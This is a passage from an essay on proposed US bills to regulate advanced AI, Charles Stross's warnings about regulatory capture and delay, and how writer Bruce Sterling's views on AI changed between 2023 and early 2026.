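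Three other proposals would regulate advanced AI rather than ban it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models did to others without being told to. None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

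Sterling's list contained nothing as ordinary as regulation, but Stross's talk credited regulation with giving cars seat belts and crumple zones. He also warned that regulators often fail. They may have to recruit from the industry they oversee, since few other people understand it, and the recruits may go on helping their old colleagues. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could easily have this problem.

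Regulators can also act too late. Stross's example was the European rule on website cookies, which he thought would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s but took effect in 2011. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as OpenAI's agents took to double their success rate.

A national law also doesn't answer Vinge's old objection about rivals. In January, Sterling and Lebkowsky discussed a Chinese technology forum's 91-page set of predictions for 2049, which had artificial superintelligence first on its list of ten. Sterling wrote, "I think it's a manifesto," and didn't dismiss it as propaganda or hype. His world government would at least have covered China, but nobody in Congress is proposing one.

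### Has Sterling changed his mind?

In *It's Here!*, an essay for *Newsweek*, Sterling (2023) compared the excitement over ChatGPT to Mardi Gras, with the remorse of Lent well on its way. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* (2023), he marvelled at the mobs of volunteers building AI "at fantastic speed", and said the spectacle was wonderful as long as you weren't responsible for the outcome. In *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023* (2023), a LessWrong reader summed up his position as expecting a hangover rather than a singularity. The reader suspected that Sterling saw language models as a false dawn, but bet that he was wrong.

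By January 2025 Sterling was distinguishing AI from the way companies used it. In his and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2025*, he blamed business for "slop", the mass of worthless text and images that people generate with AI, and wrote that "slop is not inherent in AI as a technology". He pointed out that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had won a Nobel Prize for work that wasn't slop, and that machine translation made mistakes but never turned what he read into slop.

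A year later he admitted to a bigger surprise. He had expected shrinking populations, but "didn't anticipate at all" a flood of artificial entities that could hear, talk, see, translate, make jokes and psychoanalyse people. He called them "not remotely human", and compared them to papier-mâché that a society might use to fill its cracks when nobody was being born. He found the trend so strange that it felt like a "collective hallucination".

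Programmers he respected also told him that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had given them "godlike powers". In a 2004 talk he had mocked clever people for thinking that more intelligence would make them godlike, and he now used another comparison from that talk. "I wouldn't believe that the acid is 'godlike,'" he told Lebkowsky. "I'm ready to believe that it's like acid."

LSD is a poor comparison for a program that works, because a programmer can run the code the next morning and see whether it does its job, while an acid trip may leave someone with only the memory of a profound insight. Sterling seems to have partly accepted this, since he also wrote that coders who encountered Claude Code were finding they had to stop being "software-typists" and learn to organise and design instead.

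So he has changed his mind about what machines can do, but not about the singularity. Later that January he told Lebkowsky that he regarded disillusionment as "something more like a vaccine" than a cause for sadness. He wrote this eight months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. At that point, the most startling news from his friends was how quickly they could write software.
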